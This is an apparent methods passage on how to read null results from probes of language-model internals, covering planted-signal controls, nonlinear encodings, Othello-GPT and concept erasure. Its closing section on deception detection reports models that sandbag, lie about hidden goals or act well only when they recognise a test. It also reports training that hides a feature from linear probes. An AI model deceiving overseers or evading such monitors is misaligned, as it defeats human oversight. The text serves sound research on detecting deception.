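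They used DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. For each puzzle the model solved, they took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, if it had not yet named the right one. This gave 353 positions for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. They trained two probes of the same design at these positions. One predicted the next candidate the model would name and was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for chance. The other predicted the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for chance.

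Han and colleagues decided beforehand that a detection required an accuracy at least three standard errors above chance, or about 0.248 here. The final-answer probe fell below that threshold. To find out what it could have detected, they added the model's own vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state at three strengths and retrained the probe. They did the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Planted dose | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
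|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| One tenth | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| About one thirtieth | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| None (observed result) | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Chance | 0.186 | 0.192 |
| Three standard errors above chance | 0.248 | 0.259 |

The probe clearly detected one tenth of the full dose in both models. At one thirtieth, the result fell short of the threshold in Llama and only just reached it in Qwen, so a repeat of the Qwen experiment would miss a signal of that strength about half the time. The probe's detection limit is therefore between one thirtieth and one tenth of the full dose.

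Han and colleagues conclude that the Qwen data are consistent with a real signal weaker than about one thirtieth of the planted dose. The data are also consistent with a somewhat stronger signal, since the 95% interval around 0.221 runs from about 0.18 to 0.26, which includes the 0.249 recovered at one thirtieth of the dose but not the 0.317 recovered at one tenth. In Llama, the observed accuracy was higher than the accuracy with the smallest dose added. Adding a signal should not make the answer harder to read, so the noise in these accuracies must be larger than the effect of that dose.

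The threshold of three standard errors is strict. Qwen's accuracy of 0.221 is 1.7 standard errors above chance, which would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test (p = 0.045). An accuracy of 0.232 on a larger set of 883 positions did pass the threshold, but some of those positions came after the model had named the answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the smaller set lacks the signal or has too few positions to show it.

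The same control on logic puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, used 379 positions. The probe recovered the full dose with 0.879 accuracy, but one tenth of the dose gave 0.177, barely above the 0.173 expected by chance. A power formula would give almost the same detection limit for 379 positions as for 353, yet the probe was much less sensitive on this task. The probe's null result on these puzzles (0.166) is therefore weaker evidence of absence.

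### When the control or the probe fails

Han and colleagues also looked for the final answer before the model had written any reasoning, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They ran the control before looking at the real result. In their first design, they derived each option's vector from its text. The options in a question often have similar meanings, and the probe failed to recover the planted answer. They recorded this attempt as uninformative.

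They then replaced the text vectors with four fixed codes, one for each option's position in the list. This time the probe recovered the planted answer with an accuracy of 1.000 at full dose and 0.882 at one tenth. On the real hidden states its accuracy was 0.266, compared with 0.250 for chance. They changed their label for this result from "No Early Belief", used in an internal plan, to "Final-Answer Signal Not Detected" to avoid implying evidence of absence. They also note that this was not an equivalence test. The published z-value of 1.26 implies a standard error of about 0.013, so the data are compatible with an accuracy of up to about 0.29.

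Running the control first removes the temptation, after seeing a null result, to accept a weak control that supports it or to adjust the control until it passes.

A later experiment by Han and colleagues failed during probe training. It was meant to compare two models on two tasks, using a probe that reads every hidden state up to a given position and learns how to weight them. On DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of the 12 probes trained to predict the next candidate. With Qwen3-8B, the loss ended between 1.80 and 1.91, above the roughly 1.79 that guessing evenly among the candidates would give.

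They published no accuracies for either case, following the rule that "a probe that does not train is not a null". If they had reported chance-level accuracies from the probes that failed to train as a null result, readers might have concluded that the information was missing. That conclusion would probably have been wrong, because the smaller probe had predicted the next candidate in Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy on the same kind of puzzle, though at selected positions and with the model's built-in thinking mode switched off.

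Training loss is easy to check, but a falling loss doesn't show that a probe could have found the property. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, on hidden states from before the reasoning began. Training accuracy rose from 0.300 for the smallest probe to 0.959 for the largest, but accuracy on held-out puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, around chance. The larger probes had memorised their examples, and only a test with a planted signal could show whether they would also have learned a weak pattern that generalises.

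The probe that weights all earlier positions did train on Qwen3-8B with MMLU questions, and it could predict the model's final answer. On 467 held-out questions, its accuracy was 0.63 above the baseline for the final answer and 0.23 above for the next option the model would mention. Before the model had mentioned any option, accuracy for the final answer was already 0.40 above the baseline. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so its predictions reflected the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

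Han and colleagues call this a counterexample to their earlier pattern. They cannot say what caused the reversal, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed at once. In an exploratory run on Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer was also more readable than the next option on MMLU. A null result on one task, even with a successful control, therefore does not show that the same model lacks the signal on another task.

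### A detection limit above the observed signal

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, used a planted signal to interpret a null result. Truong tested whether 15 measurements of the internals of a checkpoint, a copy of a network saved during training, could identify a checkpoint from another run that would respond in the same way to a change in training. Truong trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97, briefly tripled the weight decay (a training penalty that shrinks the weights) at each checkpoint, and measured the effect on later performance.

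Adding these 15 measurements to simpler ones, such as the current loss, improved the matching by 16.1%. Truong then made 100 placebo versions by taking the part of these measurements that the simpler ones could not predict and swapping it between runs. Thirty of the placebos did at least as well as the real measurements, so the improvement was not distinguishable from the placebo effect.

For the positive control, Truong planted a signal known to predict the response, at doses from zero to four times the standard deviation of the swapped part. At a dose of 0.5, about 20% of placebos still matched the planted version. This fell to 1.6% at a dose of 1 and stayed there at higher doses.

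Truong converted the doses to a scale that also applies to the real measurements. Planting a signal as large as the existing variation multiplies the total standard deviation by √2, so the signal is about 1/√2, or 0.71, of the new total. On this scale, the test became reliable at 0.710, about 7.7 times the 0.092 that the real measurements scored.

The abstract concludes that simple insensitivity is unlikely to explain the null result. This is true for signals near 0.710 or above, but the control shows that the test would probably have missed a signal of 0.092. The body of the paper makes no claim about signals below the threshold. By the same arithmetic, a dose of 0.5 corresponds to a signal of about 0.45, so the real threshold lies between 5 and 7.7 times the observed signal.

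The 15 measurements probably contain information about how checkpoints respond, because within a single run they predicted the responses with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on held-out data. The null result doesn't show whether this information is too weak to match checkpoints across runs or only too weak for this test to detect.

### Planted, natural and trained signals

Detecting a planted signal shows that a test is sensitive to signals of the same form. Han and colleagues planted the vector for the correct candidate and note that a model might encode its answer in another direction. Truong's control covers only signals that combine linearly with the measurements, but a network may also encode a property nonlinearly.

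The direction in which the fictional team plants a signal could greatly change the detection limit. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions that vary equally and independently. A random direction then has a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 1/64, with the team's test direction, so a signal planted along it would have to be about 64 times as strong to have the same effect on the test. Planting along the test direction therefore gives a best-case detection limit. A trained probe can learn any direction, but it still detects a planted signal more easily if the researcher adds the same vector to every positive example. A real signal might appear in only 5% of them, so a careful control also plants the signal in random directions and in only some of the positives.

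It is also difficult to relate the strength, or dose, of a planted signal to that of a real one. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which uses language-model activations to predict brain recordings, reports the planted strength needed for 80% detection. It states that this threshold is specific to the simulation's scale and does not correspond to the signal-to-noise ratio of real recordings. Han and colleagues' "one tenth of a dose" has the same limitation, because nobody knows what dose a real decision would produce.

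Training a model to have the property gives a more natural scale, such as the number of times the model saw a text. Braun tested a probe for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training. In simulated activations, the method had 80% power once the planted signal raised probe accuracy by about one to two percentage points. Braun then tried it on real models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions, one set shown once and another twice. The method detected no contamination in either case.

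The simulations had been too optimistic. The method subtracts a baseline to remove differences in wording between the two sets of questions. On real text, that baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance distribution Braun tested against. Training on a question once or twice may also leave almost no trace, since another team's probe had AUCs of only 0.540 and 0.519 on the same models. Braun proposes training models on questions repeated up to 32 times, so researchers can state the detection limit as a number of exposures.

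Checking a test on models trained to have the property can also make the test look more sensitive than it is. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated text and subtracted the original's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens. An AI agent that used these differences identified the general training topic in 91% of models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

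Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the signals in narrowly trained models are artificially strong, probably because every training example shares a theme. Mixing in unrelated text weakened these signals, and when half the text was unrelated, the agents no longer reliably identified the topic. Mixing sometimes also weakened the behaviour the training was meant to instil. A probe that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore miss the same property in a model that acquired it during broad training.

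Researchers can also test the probe on a natural positive, a case where the network must hold the information without any artificial signal being added. They use the same labels and the same kind of probe. In Han and colleagues' data, the hidden state one token before the model writes its answer must contain that answer, and the probe read it with an accuracy of 0.857. This checks the labels and the recording as well as the probe's training. But the signal is strong, so success is little evidence that the probe could find a weak one.

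Researchers can weaken a natural signal to find where detection fails. One rough way is to probe earlier tokens, further from the answer. Han and colleagues' accuracy fell to 0.393 four tokens before the answer and to 0.182, about chance, sixteen tokens before, but the strength of the signal at each distance is unknown. Diluting the examples, as Hai and Li did with unmarked sentences, gives more control because it keeps the network's own form of encoding and lets researchers set the exact share of informative examples.

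## Properties a probe can miss however large the sample

Suppose the fictional team repeats its study with a million prompts per group and observes a d of exactly zero at every layer. The 95% confidence interval at each layer is about −0.003 to 0.003, so the team can rule out any meaningful difference between the group means along its chosen direction. Its claim that "the model does not encode the property" may still be false, because the network may represent the property in a form this test cannot detect. Whether the claim is false also depends on what the team means by "encode".

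### Four meanings of "does not encode"

Researchers use the phrase for at least four different claims:

- No information. The hidden state is statistically independent of the property. It has the same distribution with and without the property, so no probe of any kind could do better than guessing.
- No linear signal. No linear probe predicts the property better than a constant guess, even with unlimited data.
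- No signal for a stated kind of probe. For example, neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units fail on the hidden states from layer 20 at the last token of the prompt.
- No use. The network's output does not depend on any information about the property in the hidden state.

If a hidden state has no information about a property, every kind of probe fails on it. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but has no linear signal. A network can carry information that it never uses, so Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, treats information and use as separate criteria for saying that a network represents a property.

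Harding tests for information with a probe, using a bound from information theory. Let H be the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the hidden state, and L the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new examples, both in bits. The information I that the hidden state holds about the property then satisfies

I ≥ H − L

For a balanced yes-or-no property, H is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the hidden state holds at least 0.7 bits of information about the property. A probe that only guesses has a loss of 1 bit, which shows only that the hidden state holds at least 0 bits, and this is true of any hidden state. A failed probe therefore doesn't put an upper limit on the information. Harding defines hidden states as informative if and only if someone can find a successful probe. Under that definition, a claim of no information covers every possible probe, but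 a study usually tries only one or two kinds.

### Why the information is almost always there

Read literally, the claim that a hidden state contains no information about a property is false for nearly every property of a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The theorem covers transformers that predict the next token, provided that their components are smooth functions, their starting weights are random and training consists of a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

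The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is analytic, meaning roughly that it is smooth enough for its behaviour in one small region to determine it everywhere. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights where the distance is not zero, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume, and gradient steps cannot move them onto it.

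The hidden state therefore determines the prompt and every property that the prompt determines, including whether it contains an even number of letters. Nikolaou and colleagues tested six language models on 100,000 prompts, compared about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical hidden states. They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small in about 28 seconds per prompt. They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing.

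That conclusion does not apply to properties that the prompt leaves open, such as the random labels in Hai and Li's experiment, or to later text that the earlier text does not predict. The theorem shows only that hidden states differ, not by how much, and the smallest distance between any two prompts after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001. The recovery algorithm also had the network's weights and the hidden states at every position, whereas a probe has to learn from labelled examples.

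The theorem holds for untrained networks too, so the presence of information in this sense is not evidence of what a network has learned. A claim that information is absent is useful only if it is about information in a form that a stated kind of probe, or the rest of the network, can use.

### Equal means defeat every linear probe

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from hidden states, proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the mean hidden state is the same with and without the property. This holds for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy.

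One half of the proof is that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if the two groups have the same mean hidden state. Because the loss is convex and the probe is linear, the probe's average loss on each group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If the means are equal, the probe gives the same output at both, so its average loss is at least that of a constant guess.

For the other half, start from the best constant guess, with all the weights at zero. If p is the share of positive examples and m₁ and m₀ are the mean hidden states of the two groups, the cross-entropy loss has the gradient

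−p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

with respect to the weights. Unless the means are equal, a small step in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant guess.

When the means are equal, Cohen's d is also zero along every direction, as are Hotelling's T² and the distance between the means. In real data the means are never exactly equal, so a claim of absence still needs a margin, and here the margin has to apply to the whole vector of differences between the means.

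The theorem concerns loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can still have a high AUC when the means are equal. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for every negative example. For positive examples it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%, so its mean is also 0. Ranking the examples by this number gives an AUC of 0.90, but a logistic probe trained on it would learn a constant score, with an AUC of 0.5. A probe trained to maximise the AUC would reach 0.90, so the failure comes from the training objective.

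An overall null result can also hide a signal within subgroups. He et al. applied the LEACE method to vectors that image networks compute from chest X-rays, making the mean vector the same for patients with and without a chest tube. Doctors often insert this drain when a lung has collapsed. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube.

For example, suppose that 80% of patients with a tube and 20% of patients without one have a collapsed lung, and that one number in the vector is the sum of 0.6 if the patient has a tube and −1 if the patient has a collapsed lung. The mean is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for patients with a tube and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for patients without one, so a logistic probe learns nothing from this number. But among patients with the same diagnosis, it is always 0.6 higher for those with a tube. The fictional team could look for such cases by comparing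 its two groups within each topic or template.

### A property that depends on two features

Equal means can also arise without deliberate erasure when the property is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, meaning that it is present when exactly one of them is. Suppose each sentence in a dataset mentions two people, and the property is whether they differ in gender. The network records the first person's gender as a = 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second person's as b in the same way. All four combinations are equally common.

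| First person | Second person | a | b | Genders differ? | a + b | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 1 | 1 | No | 2 | 1 |
| Woman | Man | 1 | −1 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Man | Woman | −1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | −1 |
| Man | Man | −1 | −1 | No | −2 | 1 |

Both groups have a mean of 0 for a and 0 for b, so d is zero along every direction in the plane. A logistic probe learns a constant score and is right 50% of the time, however much data it is trained on. Every linear score also has an AUC of 0.5, because its values in each group are symmetric around zero. A linear probe can be used to decode each person's gender perfectly, but not to detect whether the two genders differ.

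A nonlinear probe can classify every case correctly by computing the product a × b, which is 1 when the genders match and −1 when they differ. A neural network with two hidden units can do the same by computing the absolute value of a + b, which is 2 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A linear probe can again be more accurate than the one with the lowest loss. A linear rule that answers "same" only when a + b is above 1 gets three of the four rows right (75% accuracy). Standard training will not find it, since a constant guess has a lower cross-entropy loss than any other linear probe. A researcher who sees 50% accuracy might therefore have missed both a linear rule with 75% accuracy and a perfect nonlinear one.

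Adding the product of every pair of numbers in the hidden state to the probe's inputs would solve this case, but a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has millions of pairs, so the probe would need far more data or strong assumptions about which products matter. The probe would still fail on the exclusive-or of three features, because the two groups then have the same means, variances and correlations. Belrose and colleagues note that in the worst case the information could be encrypted, and no practical probe could decode it.

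### One feature in eight

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set a puzzle about a network that encodes one of its features nonlinearly. The network answers eight yes-or-no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a country or a part of the body. Each answer is right more than 95% of the time. At one 64-dimensional layer, linear probes recovered seven of the features with an AUC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries had an AUC of 0.487, while a small neural-network probe reached 0.987.

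The network stores whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country along the same direction. Texts that mention food project to one side of zero, and texts that do not project to the other. Texts that mention a country project close to zero on either side, and the rest project further out. The squared projection onto this direction predicted whether a text mentions a country with an AUC of 0.976.

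The network's behaviour already showed that the linear probe was wrong. The later layers compute all eight answers from these 64 numbers, so the numbers must contain the information about countries for the network to answer those questions correctly. This reasoning is harder to apply to one hidden state in a transformer, because later layers can also get information from other tokens.

One solver of the puzzle then trained a similar network, penalizing it whenever a linear probe could detect the country feature. The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.519, but a small neural-network probe still reached 0.974 and the network's answers about countries stayed 95% accurate. Training against linear probes can hide a property from them without removing it from the network.

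### Othello and the wrong labels

The researchers' choice of labels caused the best-known failure of a linear probe. In the board game Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of illegal moves among its top predictions from 93.29% to 0.01%.

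Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to test whether the network tracked the board. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, only modestly better than the 26.7% or more on an untrained copy of the network. A probe can do better than guessing "empty" without knowing any colours, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation was not a simple linear one. Probes with one hidden layer then lowered the error to 1.7% at the best layer.

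Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes for these labels were almost perfect. The table gives each paper's lowest error at any layer, though the two papers used different test games.

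| Probe and labels | Untrained network, Li and colleagues | Trained network, Li and colleagues | Trained network, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 26.7% | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 25.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | not tested | 0.4% |

The failure has the same structure as the XOR example. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour is the exclusive-or of ownership and turn. Players alternate turns, so a black disc is "mine" only about half the time. Averaged over turns, black and white discs look alike along the direction that encodes ownership. A linear probe trained only on positions with black to move should have succeeded, because "black" and "mine" are then the same label.

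Nanda explains in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network uses these labels because it plays both black and white moves. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the colours are swapped, so a network that tracks ownership needs to learn it only once.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this encoding. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden states to flip a disc in the network's internal board, then counted errors in its predictions of the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated method that Li and colleagues had used with their nonlinear probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used methods meant to avoid weaknesses in the earlier probing work and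 again found evidence that language models learn the board from lists of moves.

If Li and colleagues had stopped at linear probes, they would have had a consistent null result at every layer from a very large dataset, and an absence claim based on it would have been wrong. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem the natural labels to a person watching the game. After a linear probe fails, a team can check for this problem by considering what might reverse the sign of the signal, such as who is speaking, which language the text is in or whose turn it is, and probing each case separately.

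### Does the probe find the property or compute it?

Nonlinear probes bring the opposite risk. A hidden state that determines the whole prompt contains everything needed to compute any property of the prompt, so a powerful probe might work out the property itself. Its success would then not show that the network had already computed the property.

If the nonlinear probes in the Othello experiment had been working out the board from traces of the moves, they should also have succeeded on the untrained network. But their error there was at least 25.4%, almost the same as for linear probes, so training must have put the board into a form that a small probe can read.

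Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task has two steps, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes them:

1. Assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. "Walk" might become an adjective and "table" a verb.
2. Relabel the whole dataset with these random assignments, so that "walk" is an adjective wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe on the new labels.

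The control task's random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy. For the harder task of finding which words in a sentence depend on each other, neural-network probes were more accurate, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy.

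Low selectivity does not mean that the network lacks the property, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out parts of speech by prompting the model. It scored about 94% on the real task and 74% on the control task, making it the least selective method compared by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. But a probe can look up a word's random label only if the hidden state identifies the word, so a network that preserves word identity well makes the control task easier and selectivity lower.

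A control task should preserve the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

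Harding addresses the problem by considering only probes that resemble the ways the rest of the network could read the property, though which probes qualify remains an open question. Linear probes are good candidates, because each unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the hidden state. But the next layer can also combine these sums nonlinearly, and two units are enough for the XOR example. A reasonable approach is to report a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, each with a control. Making the probe ever larger doesn't solve the problem, because large probes can memorise their training examples, as those of Han and colleagues did.

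### Removing a direction does not remove the property

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers often delete the direction that a probe found and check whether the network's performance drops. If w is the probe's direction, with length 1, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

The original probe then gives every example the same score, because w · h′ is always zero. Its accuracy falls to chance, which can look like proof that the property is gone. If the network still performs well, the researcher may conclude that it does not use the property.

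Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this reasoning by training a new probe on the edited hidden states. The experiments used small networks that had to track a running state, such as parity (whether a string of digits has contained an odd number of ones so far). In one network, the original probe had an accuracy of 0.987, and a new probe trained after the deletion reached 0.988. Deleting one direction lowered a refitted probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of 60 runs.

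Jiang gives the example of a hidden state that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). A probe may rely entirely on the first number. Setting that number to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the rest of the network also reads y from the second number, it will perform as well as before, even though it depends on y.

Belrose and colleagues proved that some linear probe will succeed unless the two group means are equal, and deleting the first number leaves them different. For a yes-or-no property, deleting the direction that joins the two means is enough to defeat all linear probes. Here that direction is the diagonal, and deleting it turns (y, y) into a constant.

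Jiang used an older method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. On parity and a task about reordering three objects, deleting a single direction had reduced the networks' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The single deletions had given null results because deleting one direction could not remove the property.

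The procedure often removed close to 100 of 128 directions, which may also have damaged other information. Random directions are only a partial control for this, since they are less likely to carry anything the network uses. Belrose and colleagues' method is more precise. It removed 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT by deleting 17 dimensions, whereas the repeated procedure deleted 360 and a probe could still do better than guessing. When they removed parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded parts of speech.

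Even deleting everything a linear probe can read about a property does not settle whether a network uses it. In one of Jiang's runs on parity, a refitted probe scored 0.514 (chance is 0.5) after 23 directions were deleted, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network may have had a nonlinear copy of the parity at that layer or obtained it by another route. Jiang leaves removing nonlinear copies as an open problem, citing earlier work in which protecting against one kind of nonlinear probe did not protect against another.

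## Claims that a model does not represent deception

A language model that can follow the plot of a spy novel must represent the concept of deception in some form, so the claim that it does not is almost certainly false. Developers usually want to make a narrower claim, that the model did not deceive anyone in the cases they examined or has no disposition to do so. A false positive from a deception test wastes time on an investigation, while a false negative may lead the developer to release an unsafe model and drop other checks.

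The evidence for such a claim is also poor, because researchers have few examples of a model deceiving anyone without being told to, and they disagree about which examples count.

### The missing examples

A positive control for deception needs cases in which a model is known to be deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have such cases. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome. Labeling a transcript as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

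Some behaviour that looks strategic may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A sleeper agent that misbehaves when its input contains a trigger could be more like the insect. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what the model's audience seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

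Other examples may be role play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but writing dialogue for a character who lies is not lying.

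A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini that it was not Qwen. A researcher who labelled its answers as lies might have mislabelled sincere mistakes.

Smith and colleagues think several workarounds, including training a known belief into a model and studying deception "in the wild", help but are not enough. For example, if researchers take labels from the model's written reasoning, they will label as honest any deception that the model does not write down. A probe could miss all such deception and still get a perfect score.

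If a probe cannot separate "deceptive" from "honest" transcripts, it may have missed the deception, or the transcripts may not have contained any. More data cannot resolve this ambiguity.

### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose a random share e of the examples in each group is mislabelled. If the true groups differ by d, the group labelled deceptive has a mean of (1 − e)d and the group labelled honest has a mean of ed, so the gap between them is (1 − 2e)d. Mixing also widens the spread within each group slightly, to √(1 + e(1 − e)d²). The table shows the effect on a true d of 0.5.

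| Wrong labels in each group | Measured d | Prompts per group for 80% power | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 63 | 70% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 79 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 101 | 51% |
| 20% | 0.29 | 182 | 31% |
| 30% | 0.19 | 414 | 16% |

If 20% of the labels are wrong, the required sample nearly triples. The fictional team would not notice, because wrong labels leave the standard error almost unchanged. Wrong labels also pull the estimate towards zero, which could even make an equivalence test pass.

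Published error rates are lower than 20%, but they can leave out mistakes that labellers share. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in software development, two researchers independently labelled 100 responses, 50 from each of two types of scenario. They agreed on 92% of one set and 90% of the other. If their mistakes were independent, these figures imply an error rate of 4% to 5% per person. But two people can also agree because they apply the same wrong criteria, such as counting role play as deception.

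Random labeling errors weaken a signal, and a larger sample can compensate. But if every example labeled "deceptive" is role play, the study measures role play at any sample size, and its null result provides no evidence about whether the model represents strategic deception.

### When the text gives the behaviour away

Many deception datasets contain written clues, such as a system prompt that tells the model to lie, and a probe can score well by detecting the clue. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

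The study also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models the AUC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. If a transcript revealed nothing about sandbagging, a negative probe result would be almost no evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, because the probe would be about equally likely to give that result if it were. An auditor who knew only the 0.89 would overestimate the probe's sensitivity on such transcripts.

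The 0.51 is itself a null result with more than one possible explanation. The probes may have missed a signal in the hidden states, or training may have taught the model to answer badly by reflex, with no internal state that corresponds to deliberate sandbagging.

Better probes can find a signal even when the text reveals nothing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. A reader can check these falsehoods, mostly against earlier text in the same transcript, so labelling them did not require judging intent. The paper estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgement as the truth. Its largest probe is a small transformer that combines hidden states from six layers and many tokens.

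They then tested the probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Training had given the goal to only one of them, so its denials were lies and the other model's were honest. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

In 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models with hidden goals and found the probes ineffective. Later that year, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that their own probes were highly effective in the same setting. It would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier null result that such models carry no sign of lying that a probe could read.

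The new result is limited as evidence about natural deception. Researchers instilled the hidden goals through training, and Minder and colleagues found that narrow training can leave unusually strong traces. A direct denial is also easier to detect than sandbagging, because the model asserts a specific falsehood at a known point in the text.

### Null results that change with the prompt

A probe's direction usually comes from contrasting two kinds of prompt, and the researcher chooses the wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much that choice matters for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested. This is relevant to deception because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

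Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as real use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs averaged 0.37.

A test along one direction may barely detect a signal along another. If the noise is equal in all directions, a signal with d = 0.5 along one direction has d = 0.19 along a direction at a cosine of 0.37. The fictional team's power at a single layer would drop from 70% to about 15%, and it would need about seven times as many prompts to return to 70%. A null result with one wording therefore does not establish a null result for another wording of the same idea.

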